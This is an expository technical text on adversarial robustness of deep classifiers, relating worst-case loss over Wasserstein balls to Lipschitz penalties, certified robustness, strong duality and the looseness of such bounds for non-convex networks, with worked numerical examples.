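# Wasserstein Robustness, Lipschitz Regularisation and Certificates for Deep Networks

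## Wasserstein balls, Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class ("cat", "lorry", "ship") and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversary tries to make the output wrong by altering each picture by up to a small fixed amount, called the budget. The classifier's owner wants an error rate that no adversary with that budget can exceed, even with a method nobody has invented yet.

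Distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions made when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain, may provide such a number. One of its theorems concerns the worst average loss over all distributions close to the training data, where a loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Under suitable conditions, this worst case equals the average loss on the training data plus the budget (how far the distributions may be from the training data) times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss can change with the input. Whether this is useful to the owner of a deep network depends on the exact meanings of "close", "budget" and "Lipschitz constant".

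### Adversarial examples and adversarial risk

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem to find the change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that looks the same as a legitimate one but makes the model err. Such inputs take little computation to find, but random noise of the same size rarely produces one, so ordinary testing misses them.

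A norm measures the size of a change, so the choice of norm determines what "slightly" means. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The same change to a picture can have very different sizes under the two norms. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. An l-infinity limit of 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, lets the adversary shift every one of them by up to 8. Shifting them all by 8 makes a change of l2 length 8 × √3,072, about 443, or 1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

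Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the quantity that the owner cares about. For a budget ε,

adversarial risk = average over (x, y) of the largest loss ℓ(x′, y) among all x′ within distance ε of x,

where x is an input and y its true label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is the error rate under the best possible attack. Ordinary expected risk uses the loss at x itself, and a model can score well on it while doing arbitrarily badly at particular points. The opposite extreme would be the largest loss over every possible input, but nobody can search that space, and nobody knows the correct label at most points in it. A small ε removes the labelling problem, because a picture of a cat that has barely changed is still a picture of a cat. The search problem remains.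 Even inside a small ball around one image, finding the true maximum is generally intractable for a deep network.

### Transport plans and Wasserstein distance

Adversarial risk considers moving one input at a time, whereas distributionally robust optimisation considers moving the whole dataset at once and so needs a way to measure the move. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) compares two distributions to two piles of sand. A transport plan, or coupling, describes how to reshape one pile into the other by specifying what share of the sand at each origin goes to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs (z, z′) in which z follows the first distribution and z′ the second. The ground cost is the penalty for moving one unit of sand from z to z′.

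Usually that price is a distance d(z, z′) raised to some power p. The Wasserstein distance of order p comes from the cheapest plan:

Wp(P, Q) = [ minimum over plans of the average of d(z, z′)^p ]^(1/p).

W1 is therefore the average distance moved, and W2 is the root mean square distance. As p grows, the longest distances dominate the average, and in the limit W-infinity is the longest distance that any sand has to travel under the best plan, regardless of how much sand travels that far.

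An example on a line shows the difference. We start with a quarter of the sand at each of 0, 10, 20 and 30, and change the pile in three ways. Grains never cross in the optimal transport plan on a line, so the obvious plan is the best one in each case.

| Change to the data | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four points move right by 1 | (1+1+1+1)/4 = 1 | √((1+1+1+1)/4) = 1 | 1 |
| Only the point at 30 moves, by 4 | (0+0+0+4)/4 = 1 | √((0+0+0+16)/4) = 2 | 4 |
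| One hundredth of all the sand leaves 30 and moves by 100 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | √(0.01 × 10,000) = 10 | 100 |

All three changes move the distribution by the same W1 distance. The last is possible because a transport plan may split the mass at a point, moving a small fraction of it very far and leaving the rest in place.

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance ρ of a reference distribution, which is normally the training data with equal weight on each example. The distributionally robust risk is the largest expected loss over that ball:

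Rp(ρ) = largest average loss under Q, over all Q with Wp(Q, training data) ≤ ρ.

In the four-point example, the W1 ball of radius 1 contains all three altered piles, while the W2 and W-infinity balls of radius 1 contain only the first. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives the general rule that a higher order p makes the distance larger, so the ball and the risk are smaller at the same radius. It also shows that, apart from a technicality at the edge of the ball, the W-infinity risk equals the adversarial risk, where every input can move by up to ε. An upper limit on R1(ε) is therefore also an upper limit on adversarial risk, though it may be loose because it must also cover cases like the one in the example where a small fraction of the pile moves a distance of 100.

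Training data consist of inputs with labels, so the ground cost needs a price for changing a label too. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, write it as

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ |y − y′|,

with κ the price of moving a label by one unit. The usual convention sets κ to infinity: labels never change, and the adversary can spend the budget only on inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this counterintuitive as a model of uncertain data, because it pretends that the outputs carry no uncertainty at all. For adversarial examples the convention is a natural fit, since the attacker alters the picture and not the thing in it. It does exclude mislabelled training data from the guarantee. The set of permitted destinations matters as well. Pixel intensities lie in a known interval, so a move of 100 may lead to something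 that is not an image, and a bound that allows such moves guards against adversaries who cannot exist.

### Lipschitz constants and dual norms

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

L = largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs x ≠ x′.

A function with a Lipschitz constant of 3 can change by at most 3 when its input moves by 1, and by at most 0.3 when its input moves by 0.1. Work on robustness uses two constants that are easy to confuse, one for the network's scores and one for the loss, which is computed from those scores. Constants multiply under composition, so if a score changes by at most 3 per unit of input, and the loss by at most 2 per unit of score, the loss changes by at most 6 per unit of input. The true figure may be lower, because the two functions may not be steepest in the same place.

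Brau and colleagues point out that the predicted class has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps when the input crosses the boundary between two classes. The error count also jumps, from 0 to 1. A Lipschitz argument therefore has to use the scores or a continuous loss, and then relate the result to error rates.

For a linear function the constant has a closed form. Let f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, with weights w = (3, −4). If the adversary has an l2 budget of 1, the best move is along w itself and changes f by √(9 + 16) = 5. With an l-infinity budget of 1, the adversary can shift both coordinates by a full unit, choosing the sign each time, and f changes by 3 + 4 = 7. These two numbers are dual norms of w. In general the dual norm is

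‖w‖* = largest value of ⟨w, x⟩ over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1,

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The dual of l2 is l2 again. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the sum of absolute values. In two dimensions the choice hardly matters, but a weight of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives an l2 norm of about 0.55 and an l1 norm of about 31. A Lipschitz constant quoted without its norm is not much use.

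With these definitions the link between the two halves of the subject fits on one line. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then

R1(ρ) ≤ average loss on the training data + ρL,

since sand that moves an average distance of ρ can raise the average loss by at most ρL. This is the Lipschitz bound. Chu notes that it is tight for linear models. Deep networks are another matter.

### Attacks and certificates

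Most reported robustness figures come from attacks, usually projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted ball. If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3, the smallest change that fools the model is at most 0.3. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the ways in which a model can look robust when it is not: the chosen attack is too weak, its optimisation is badly conditioned, or the model's gradients are masked, so the attack cannot use them to find a direction that raises the loss.

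Uesato and colleagues measured how large the resulting error can be by attacking published defences again with a method that needs no gradients. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, had an accuracy of 75% under the original style of evaluation and less than 10% under the new one. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, kept an accuracy of about 47%. The new attack did not lower this last figure much, but a different attack still might, so the true accuracy could be lower.

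A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set alters the prediction, whatever algorithm the adversary runs. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) explains that an attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change needed to fool the model, while a security guarantee requires a lower bound. A certified radius is such a lower bound for one input. For a whole test set, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under the best known attack.

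That gap can be wide. In an early example, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a small network that misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its certificate proved that no attack with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. On those two numbers alone, the true adversarial error could be anything from 4.2% to 35%. Testing the network with attacks can raise the lower bound, but only a better proof can reduce the upper bound.

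Robustness and certifiability are thus separate properties, which Brau and colleagues call logically independent. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary is a one-line calculation, but the classifier is still fragile if those distances are tiny. For networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a certified radius can be computed from the gap between the two highest scores with little extra computation. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within that radius, but even a confidently wrong prediction can be certified. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

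### Four tests for a usable bound

A bound is useful to a classifier's owner only if it is valid, non-vacuous and computable for the deployed network, and covers a threat the owner faces. A bound can meet any three of these conditions without meeting the fourth.

A bound is valid if the true worst case never exceeds it. Some plausible substitutes for the Lipschitz constant don't give a valid bound. A common one is the average of the loss's gradient norms at the data points. The result may be a good estimate, but Chu points out that it is an approximation that becomes accurate as the budget shrinks to zero, not a true upper bound at any fixed budget.

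A bound is vacuous if it is true but excludes nothing. Suppose a loss lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.05 on the data, and the budget is ρ = 0.1. With L = 2, the Lipschitz bound is 0.25, which is useful. With L = 200, it is 20.05, which is correct but vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. Vacuous bounds are the more likely failure for deep networks, because the computationally easy way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers, and Brau and colleagues describe this product as typically far too pessimistic.

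Tighter answers exist in principle but can be hard to compute. Exact verification of a network built from ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero) is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The computation must also use the deployed model's weights. A constant computed for a smaller related model, or for the same model before its last round of training, gives no bound for the deployed model.

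A certificate's relevance depends on the norm, the budget and the ground cost together. A proof about l2 changes of length 0.1 covers changes too faint to see, but not a rotated photograph or a sticker on a road sign, which move the pixels much further. The ground cost is usually infinite for label changes, so the proof also excludes an adversary who tampers with the training labels. A W1 budget limits how far inputs move on average, whereas the model's owner may be worried about an attacker who can shift every picture by the full ε, or one who cares only about a single picture.

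## How the worst case over a Wasserstein ball becomes a Lipschitz penalty

The Lipschitz bound follows from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. They showed that the W1 distance between two distributions equals the largest gap between a function's averages under the two, over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If a loss has Lipschitz constant L, its averages under the two distributions therefore differ by at most L times the W1 distance.

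This proves the bound, but not that any distribution in the ball raises the average loss by close to ρL. If none does, the bound is needlessly pessimistic. A longer argument, which rewrites the adversary's problem as a search over a single number, shows whether the bound is tight and what the worst distributions look like.

### Origins of the theorem

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea of optimising against a worst-case distribution to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Later work mostly used sets of distributions with given moments. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible ones that plentiful data would rule out. Balls around the observed data avoid this problem because their radius can shrink as data accumulate.

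The most popular distance for such balls was relative entropy, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, object that two distributions can produce nearly identical samples and still be infinitely far apart by this measure. For example, if every picture in a training set changes slightly, none of the new pictures occurs in the old set, so the relative entropy is infinite. Relative entropy is therefore useless against adversarial examples. Wasserstein distance can handle them because a small change to every picture moves the distribution only a short distance.

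Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) showed in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that, for many common losses, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball can be computed by solving a finite convex programme, which standard software does efficiently. The best earlier method searched for the worst distribution by non-convex optimisation, which required a lot of computation and was not guaranteed to find it.

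They chose ρ large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high confidence, so that the worst case would bound the expected loss on new data. With N examples of m coordinates each, the required radius shrinks only like N^(−1/m), so halving it for CIFAR-10 images, where m = 3,072, would take 2^3,072 times as many images. Wu, Li and Mao (2022) report in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that later analyses reach a rate of N^(−1/2) in some settings, including linear models. The need for more data to shrink the radius doesn't arise when the theorem is applied to robustness, because ρ is then the adversary's budget, which doesn't depend on the sample size.

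### Strong duality

Let z be an example (an input with its label), ℓ(z) its loss, and c(z′, z) the ground cost of a move from z to z′. Strong duality is the equation

largest average loss over the ball = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + average over training examples z of [ supremum over z′ of ℓ(z′) − λ·c(z′, z) ] }.

The supremum is the largest value, or the limit if no z′ attains it. The cost is the distance ρ for W1 and ρ^p for higher orders p. The right side replaces the left side's search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one unknown, λ, and a separate search over z′ for each training example.

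The derivation follows Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn and starts by splitting the transport plan by training example. With N examples, each holding 1/N of the mass, a plan consists of N distributions that specify how each example's mass is spread over its destinations. The adversary looks for the plan that gives the highest average loss with an average transport cost of at most ρ.

Now suppose that the adversary may exceed the transport budget ρ, but we subtract λ ≥ 0 from its expected loss for every unit of transport above ρ and add λ for every unit below. A plan within the budget scores at least as high as before, because its adjustment is never negative. The highest score over all plans is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case for any λ ≥ 0.

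Replacing the shared transport budget with a penalty λ also lets the adversary treat each example separately. For each z, it chooses the destination with the highest loss after subtracting λ times the transport cost. Splitting the probability mass at z between several destinations never does better than sending all of it to the best one, so the maximum for each z is the expression in square brackets. Each λ gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, and the minimum over λ selects the lowest bound.

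The argument so far shows only that the left side is at most the right side. The two are equal because the worst-case loss is a concave function of the budget. It is concave because the adversary can apply one plan to half of every example's probability mass and another plan to the other half, which gives a transport cost and a loss halfway between those of the two plans. At any point on a concave curve, some straight line touches the curve and never goes below it. The best λ is the slope of that line at budget ρ. With a penalty of λ per unit of transport, the adversary would choose to use exactly ρ, and λ is also the extra loss per unit of budget from a small increase in ρ.

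Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the equality for balls around a training set and losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Blanchet and Murthy proved it for almost any reference distribution, cost and loss, because they wanted to apply it to random processes such as an insurer's reserves over time. Their theorem also covers losses that jump, as an error count does, provided the loss takes the higher value at the jump. A few days after Blanchet and Murthy posted their paper, Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar theorem for costs that are powers of a distance, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016).

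Suppose, for example, that a classifier gets ten training inputs right, and that their distances to the nearest misclassified points are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A W1 budget of 0.6 limits the average distance moved, so the ten inputs together can move 6 units. The adversary causes the most errors by moving the three inputs closest to the boundary across it, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units and makes the worst-case error rate 30%. The dual gives the same answer. With a penalty of λ = 1/3 per unit moved, an input at distance d contributes 1 − d/3 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the three closest inputs contribute 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The total is 0.6/3 + (2/3 + 1/3)/10 = 0.30.

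With a budget of 0.8, the two remaining units would be enough to move half of the fourth input's mass, and the worst case would be 35%. A budget of 5.5 is enough to push all ten inputs over the boundary. Increasing the budget further does not raise the worst case, so the multiplier on the budget is zero. Blanchet and Murthy show that a worst-case plan either uses the whole budget or has a multiplier of zero, with all the mass already where the loss is highest.

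### The Lipschitz constant as a price

For W1, setting λ = L gives the Lipschitz bound. Moving an example from z to z′ raises its loss by at most L times the distance, and the penalty for the move is exactly L times the distance. The adversary therefore gains nothing by moving any example, and the square bracket equals ℓ(z). The right side becomes the average loss plus ρL. The true worst case is the minimum of the right side over λ ≥ 0, so it can't be larger than this value.

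The proof requires only that L be finite, so it also covers non-convex losses, nonlinear models and any set of permitted inputs. L is infinite for a squared loss, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example of what then happens. All the data are at 0, the loss at a point r is r², and the budget is 0.1. Moving a share 0.1/r of the mass to r uses exactly the budget and gives an average loss of 0.1 × r. At r = 1,000, the adversary moves one ten-thousandth of the mass and the average loss is 100. The average loss grows without limit as r increases, so the worst case is infinite, and the same is true for any positive budget. Blanchet and Murthy state the general rule that the worst case is infinite whenever the loss grows faster than the transport cost.

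### When the bound is an equality

The bound is exact if the loss is convex in the input and inputs may move anywhere in space. The slope of a convex function along a straight line never decreases, so if the loss rises by 1.9 per unit at some point on a line, it rises at least that fast beyond that point. Along a parallel line from any other starting point, the loss reaches the same rate in the long run.

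If λ is below L, the loss has a long-run slope s between λ and L in some direction. An adversary who moves a point far enough in that direction gains about s in loss for each further unit of distance, while the penalty grows by only λ. The net gain is unbounded, so the square bracket is infinite and this λ cannot be the minimum. If λ is at least L, moving a point brings no net gain, and the objective is the average loss plus λρ, which is smallest at λ = L. The worst case is therefore exactly the average loss plus ρL.

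This is Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's theorem for convex losses. If the inputs are restricted to a region, the formula is still an upper bound but may not be exact. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends the equality to arbitrary reference distributions and infinite-dimensional spaces. When label changes are forbidden, the loss only has to be convex in the input for each fixed label. A deep network's loss is generally not convex in its input, so the formula is guaranteed only to be an upper bound.

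For linear regression, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an explicit strategy by which an adversary can approach the bound. The adversary takes a fraction γ of one example's 1/N share of the probability mass and moves it a distance of ρN/γ in the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. The average distance moved over the whole dataset is (γ/N) × (ρN/γ) = ρ, so the strategy is within budget for every γ. As γ shrinks towards zero, the adversary moves less mass further, and the average loss approaches the bound.

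Often no distribution in the ball attains the worst case. In an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, all the data sit at 0, and the loss is zero up to 1 and then rises with slope 1. With a budget of 0.1, the worst-case average loss is 0.1. Moving 1% of the mass to 10 gives an average loss of 0.09, and moving 0.1% to 100 gives 0.099. No distribution in the ball gives exactly 0.1, because at every point other than 0 the loss is smaller than the distance from 0. Moving all the data by 0.1 would leave the average loss at zero, since the loss is flat there.

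### A logistic classifier

A linear logistic classifier computes the score ⟨w, x⟩ and predicts the label +1 or −1 from its sign. Let m = y⟨w, x⟩, where y is the true label, so m is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). It is nearly flat for confident correct predictions, and its slope approaches −1 as m falls towards minus infinity.

Suppose that the weights have a dual norm of 2. Moving the input by one unit then changes m by at most 2, so the Lipschitz constant of the loss is 2. If the average loss is 0.30, the W1 budget is 0.1 and the adversary cannot change labels, the worst case is exactly

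0.30 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50.

To see how the adversary approaches this figure, suppose every training example has m = 1.05 and therefore a loss of 0.30. All the plans in the table use the same budget.

| Share of the mass moved | Distance | m after the move | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.356 |
| 10% | 1 | −0.95 | 0.398 |
| 1% | 10 | −18.95 | 0.486 |
| 0.1% | 100 | −198.95 | 0.499 |

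Concentrating the budget raises the expected loss more than spreading it because the loss is not steep where the data are. At m = 1.05 its slope is only 0.26, so a short move raises the loss by about 0.52 per unit of distance, compared with a maximum of 2. Mass must move far into the region of wrong answers before the loss rises at close to that maximum rate. The 0.356 in the first row is also the adversarial risk at ε = 0.1, because moving an input by 0.1 cannot lower m by more than 0.2. If only that kind of attack is a concern, 0.50 is a valid but loose upper bound on the risk.

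The last row is impossible for real pictures. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images are at most √3,072, or about 55, units apart in the l2 norm, and only if every pixel value goes from one end of the scale to the other. But keeping to real images may not lower the worst case much. The third row involves a move of only 10 units, which is a shift of 0.18 in every pixel value if the change is spread evenly. If a picture can move that far in the direction of the weights with its pixel values still between 0 and 1, the average loss can reach 0.486. The change would be plainly visible, so this worst case has little to do with imperceptible attacks.

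For piecewise linear losses, such as the support vector machine's, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex programme that computes the exact worst case of a linear classifier over a restricted set of inputs, such as images with bounded pixel values. The programme replaces the term ρL with extra variables for every training example.

An adversary who can split an example's mass can sometimes do more damage than one who can only move whole examples. With 1,000 training pictures, the last row of the table corresponds to moving one whole picture by 100 units, so an adversary who can only move whole pictures reaches 0.499 but never 0.50. The two adversaries do equally well if, for every choice of weights, some training example already lies where the loss is steepest. The support vector machine's loss meets this condition when no linear classifier separates the data with m at least 1 on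 every example. The logistic loss never meets it, because it is steepest only at infinity. When the condition fails, no efficient general method is known for computing the worst case over whole-picture moves, but the worst case with splitting remains easy to compute.

### Which regularisers the theorem recovers

Regularisation adds a penalty on the size of a model's weights during training, so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the training data. Such penalties long predate the theorem, and many users chose them because they worked. Researchers already knew of a connection with robustness for some models. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret with the first such result, for least-squares regression with an uncertain data matrix. Xu and colleagues later found similar equivalences for the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, and for support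 vector machines.

The Wasserstein theorem covers many of these models at once. For a linear model with unbounded inputs and fixed labels, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a penalty equal to the product of ρ, the steepest slope of the loss, and the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*.

| Model | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | max(0, 1 − m) | ρ‖w‖* |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−m)) | ρ‖w‖* |
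| Support vector regression | size of the error beyond a tolerance | ρ‖w‖* |
| Huber regression | quadratic for errors up to δ, linear with slope δ beyond | ρδ‖w‖* |
| Quantile regression | slope τ on one side of zero, 1 − τ on the other | ρ max(τ, 1 − τ)‖w‖* |

The norm in the transport cost determines which penalty appears. An l-infinity cost gives the l1 penalty of the lasso, and an l2 cost gives an l2 penalty. Choosing a regulariser therefore amounts to choosing which changes to the input have a low transport cost.

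Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that no W1 ball produces the squared l2 norm, the most common penalty. For every ρ, however, some weight on the squared penalty gives the same trained model as the ball of radius ρ. The squared-penalty training objective still need not bound that model's worst-case loss, so a guarantee requires computing ρ‖w‖* separately.

Wu and colleagues study how far such exact equivalences extend for linear models, over Wasserstein balls of every order. They identify the losses for which the worst case reduces to a classical penalty and prove that there are no others. These include squared loss over W2 balls, for which Blanchet and colleagues had already shown the equivalence. Over W1 balls, the worst case for squared loss is infinite.

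A penalty affects training only if it depends on the weights. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the newsvendor problem as an example where the penalty does not depend on the decision. The steepest slope L of the newsvendor's cost, as demand varies, is the same for every order quantity, so the penalty ρL is constant and the best order is the same with or without the adversary. The worst-case cost still rises with ρ, but by the same amount for every order quantity.

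### Label changes at finite cost

All the penalties in the table assume that the adversary can't touch the labels. Suppose instead that flipping a label from +1 to −1 or back costs κ, in the same units as distance. For a linear classifier with unbounded inputs, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive the worst case

minimum over λ ≥ L of { λρ + average of max[ loss with the true label, loss with the flipped label − κλ ] },

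where L is again the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input. The adversary now has a second way to spend the budget, and the price λ rises above L if flipping labels is the better buy.

In the logistic example, flipping the label of an example with m = 1.05 raises its loss by 1.05, from 0.30 to 1.35. At κ = 0.25 this is 4.2 per unit of budget, whereas moving the input adds at most 2. The budget of 0.1 is enough to flip 40% of the labels, so the worst-case loss is 0.30 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 0.72. If κ is above 0.525, flipping adds less than 2 per unit and the worst-case loss returns to 0.50.

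For the logistic loss, the gain from flipping a label is exactly m, so flipping gains most on the examples that the classifier gets right with the greatest confidence. A single example with m = 20 would make flipping worthwhile at any κ below 10. The formula with fixed labels is exact only when κ exceeds m/L for every training example.

In regression the label is a number, and κ is the transport cost of shifting it by one unit. The penalty is still ρ times the steepest slope of the loss times a third factor, but that factor is now the larger of ‖w‖* and 1/κ instead of ‖w‖* alone. With κ = 1, all weight vectors with ‖w‖* below 1 carry the same penalty. The adversary then does at least as well by shifting the labels as by shifting the inputs, so shrinking the weights further gives no extra protection.

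## Why the equality weakens to an upper bound for deep networks

The equality holds for convex losses because the adversary can exploit nearly the steepest slope of the loss from any starting point. A deep network's loss can be steep in one small region and much flatter everywhere else. The Lipschitz bound still holds, but the penalty ρL may then depend on a slope that the adversary cannot use when starting from the data.

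Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, give a one-dimensional example. The loss is

ℓ(x) = |x| for |x| ≤ 1, and ½|x| + ½ for |x| > 1,

and the dataset is a single point at x = 2, where the loss is 1.5. The steepest slope is 1, so the Lipschitz bound is 1.5 + ρ. But the slope is 1 only between −1 and 1, where the loss is lower than at the data point. An adversary who moves the point to the right gains ½ per unit of distance. Going left is worse: at x = −10 the loss is 5.5, a gain of 4 for a move of 12. The true worst case is therefore 1.5 + ρ/2, and half of the Lipschitz penalty is slack.

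Limits on the input widen the gap. Suppose x must stay in [−3, 3], just as a pixel value must stay within its range. The loss is then at most 2. The adversary reaches that value by moving the point from 2 to 3, so a budget beyond 1 does not increase the loss further.

| Budget ρ | Worst case, any x | Worst case, x in [−3, 3] | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
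| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 2 | 11.5 |

Recomputing the Lipschitz constant on [−3, 3] does not help, because the interval contains the steep stretch and L is still 1. When the budget is above 0.5, the bound is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible loss on any permitted input.

### Measuring the slope from the data

A sharper constant uses only slopes that start at a data point. The anchored slope of a training example z is the largest value of

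[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)] / d(z′, z)

over all permitted destinations z′ other than z, or zero if no move raises the loss. Let S be the largest anchored slope over the training data. All the mass starts at training examples, so the argument for the Lipschitz bound also works with S in place of L:

R1(ρ) ≤ average loss + ρS.

S is never larger than L, because L is the maximum over all pairs of points and S is the maximum over only the pairs that start at a training example. In the dual problem, S is the smallest multiplier λ at which no move from any training example raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved.

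In the example, S is ½, which gives the exact worst case when x is unrestricted. When x is restricted to [−3, 3] and ρ = 2, it gives a bound of 2.5, while the true worst case is 2 and the Lipschitz bound is 3.5.

Whether the bound with S is exact depends on where the steepest destination lies. Suppose one of N training examples has a destination at distance D where the ratio equals S. Moving a share ρ/D of the total mass there uses the whole budget ρ and raises the average loss by (ρ/D) × SD = ρS, the most the bound allows. The example holds only 1/N of the mass, so this works only if ρ is at most D/N. With a larger budget, the adversary has to use other examples or destinations, which may raise the loss less per unit of budget.

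The bound can be exact for only a very small range of budgets. With 50,000 training images and a destination 10 units away, that range ends at ρ = 10/50,000 = 0.0002, unless other images have equally steep destinations. If the ratio approaches S only as destinations get farther away, the bound is exact for every budget, because the adversary can move smaller and smaller shares of the mass over longer distances. If the ratio approaches S only as moves get shorter, the bound is exact only in the limit as the budget shrinks to zero.

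Anchored slopes can be finite even when the loss jumps. In the earlier example of ten correctly classified inputs at distances of 1 to 10 units from the nearest misclassified points, the error count has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the steepest anchored slope, S, is 1, from the input at distance 1. With a budget of 0.1, the bound is an error rate of 10%, which is exact because the adversary can move that one input across the boundary. With a budget of 0.6, the bound is 60%, twice the true worst case of 30%, because S depends only on the closest input and the other nine are further from the boundary.

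For some losses, S is hardly better than L. In the logistic example, every training input had a loss of 0.30 and the Lipschitz constant was 2. Even if moves are limited to 55 units, roughly the diameter of the set of CIFAR-10 images, S can be as high as 1.98, because the loss is nearly linear over most of a move that long. Anchoring helps a lot only if the steep parts of the loss are too far away to reach or if moving towards them lowers the loss.

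Computing S for a deep network is hard because it requires finding the best destination among all permitted inputs for every training example. A gradient search may find a good destination but miss a better one. It then underestimates S, so its result cannot serve as a guarantee.

### Slack and the convex envelope

Cranko and colleagues bound the slack for a non-convex loss with a formula that uses the loss's convex envelope, the greatest convex function that never exceeds the loss. In one dimension, the envelope's graph matches the loss except beneath each bump, where it is a straight line.

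Since the envelope lies below the loss, its worst case is no higher than the loss's worst case. The envelope is convex, so the equality from the previous section applies to it. Let L_env be its Lipschitz constant, and let g be the average gap between the loss and the envelope over the training data. Then

R1(ρ) ≥ average loss − g + ρL_env.

The adversary can also leave the data alone, so R1(ρ) is never below the average loss. Subtracting the better of these two lower bounds from the Lipschitz bound gives the formula:

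slack ≤ ρL − max(0, ρL_env − g).

If the loss is convex, it equals its envelope, the gap is zero and so is the slack.

In the one-dimensional example with unrestricted x, the envelope is |x|/2. Its Lipschitz constant is ½, and at x = 2 it lies 0.5 below the loss. For ρ = 2, the formula gives an upper bound of 2 − (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 on the slack, and the actual slack is 1. For any budget up to 1, the bound equals the entire penalty ρL, which is twice the actual slack. For larger budgets, the bound stays 0.5 above the actual slack, so its relative error shrinks towards zero as the budget grows.

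The formula is uninformative for a loss that stays between 0 and 1 on an unbounded input space. The loss's convex envelope is then bounded above on the whole space, so it must be constant. This makes L_env zero, and as far as the formula shows, the slack could be as large as the whole penalty. For unbounded losses, the obstacle is computation. Cranko and colleagues reduce finding the largest gap between a loss and its envelope to a finite-dimensional maximisation, but the problem is generally not concave, and for inputs with n coordinates it requires optimising over n + 1 points in the input space. For CIFAR-10, that means 3,073 images of 3,072 values each, or about 9.4 million unknowns.

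Cranko and colleagues also prove a tightness result for compact sets of inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They show that the formula's limit on the largest slack over all data distributions on the set cannot be improved. This does not prove that the Lipschitz bound is close to the true worst-case loss for image data. The proof uses a distribution with all its mass at the point where the loss is highest. An adversary who has to stay in the set cannot increase the loss on such data, so the worst case equals the current loss and the entire penalty is slack.

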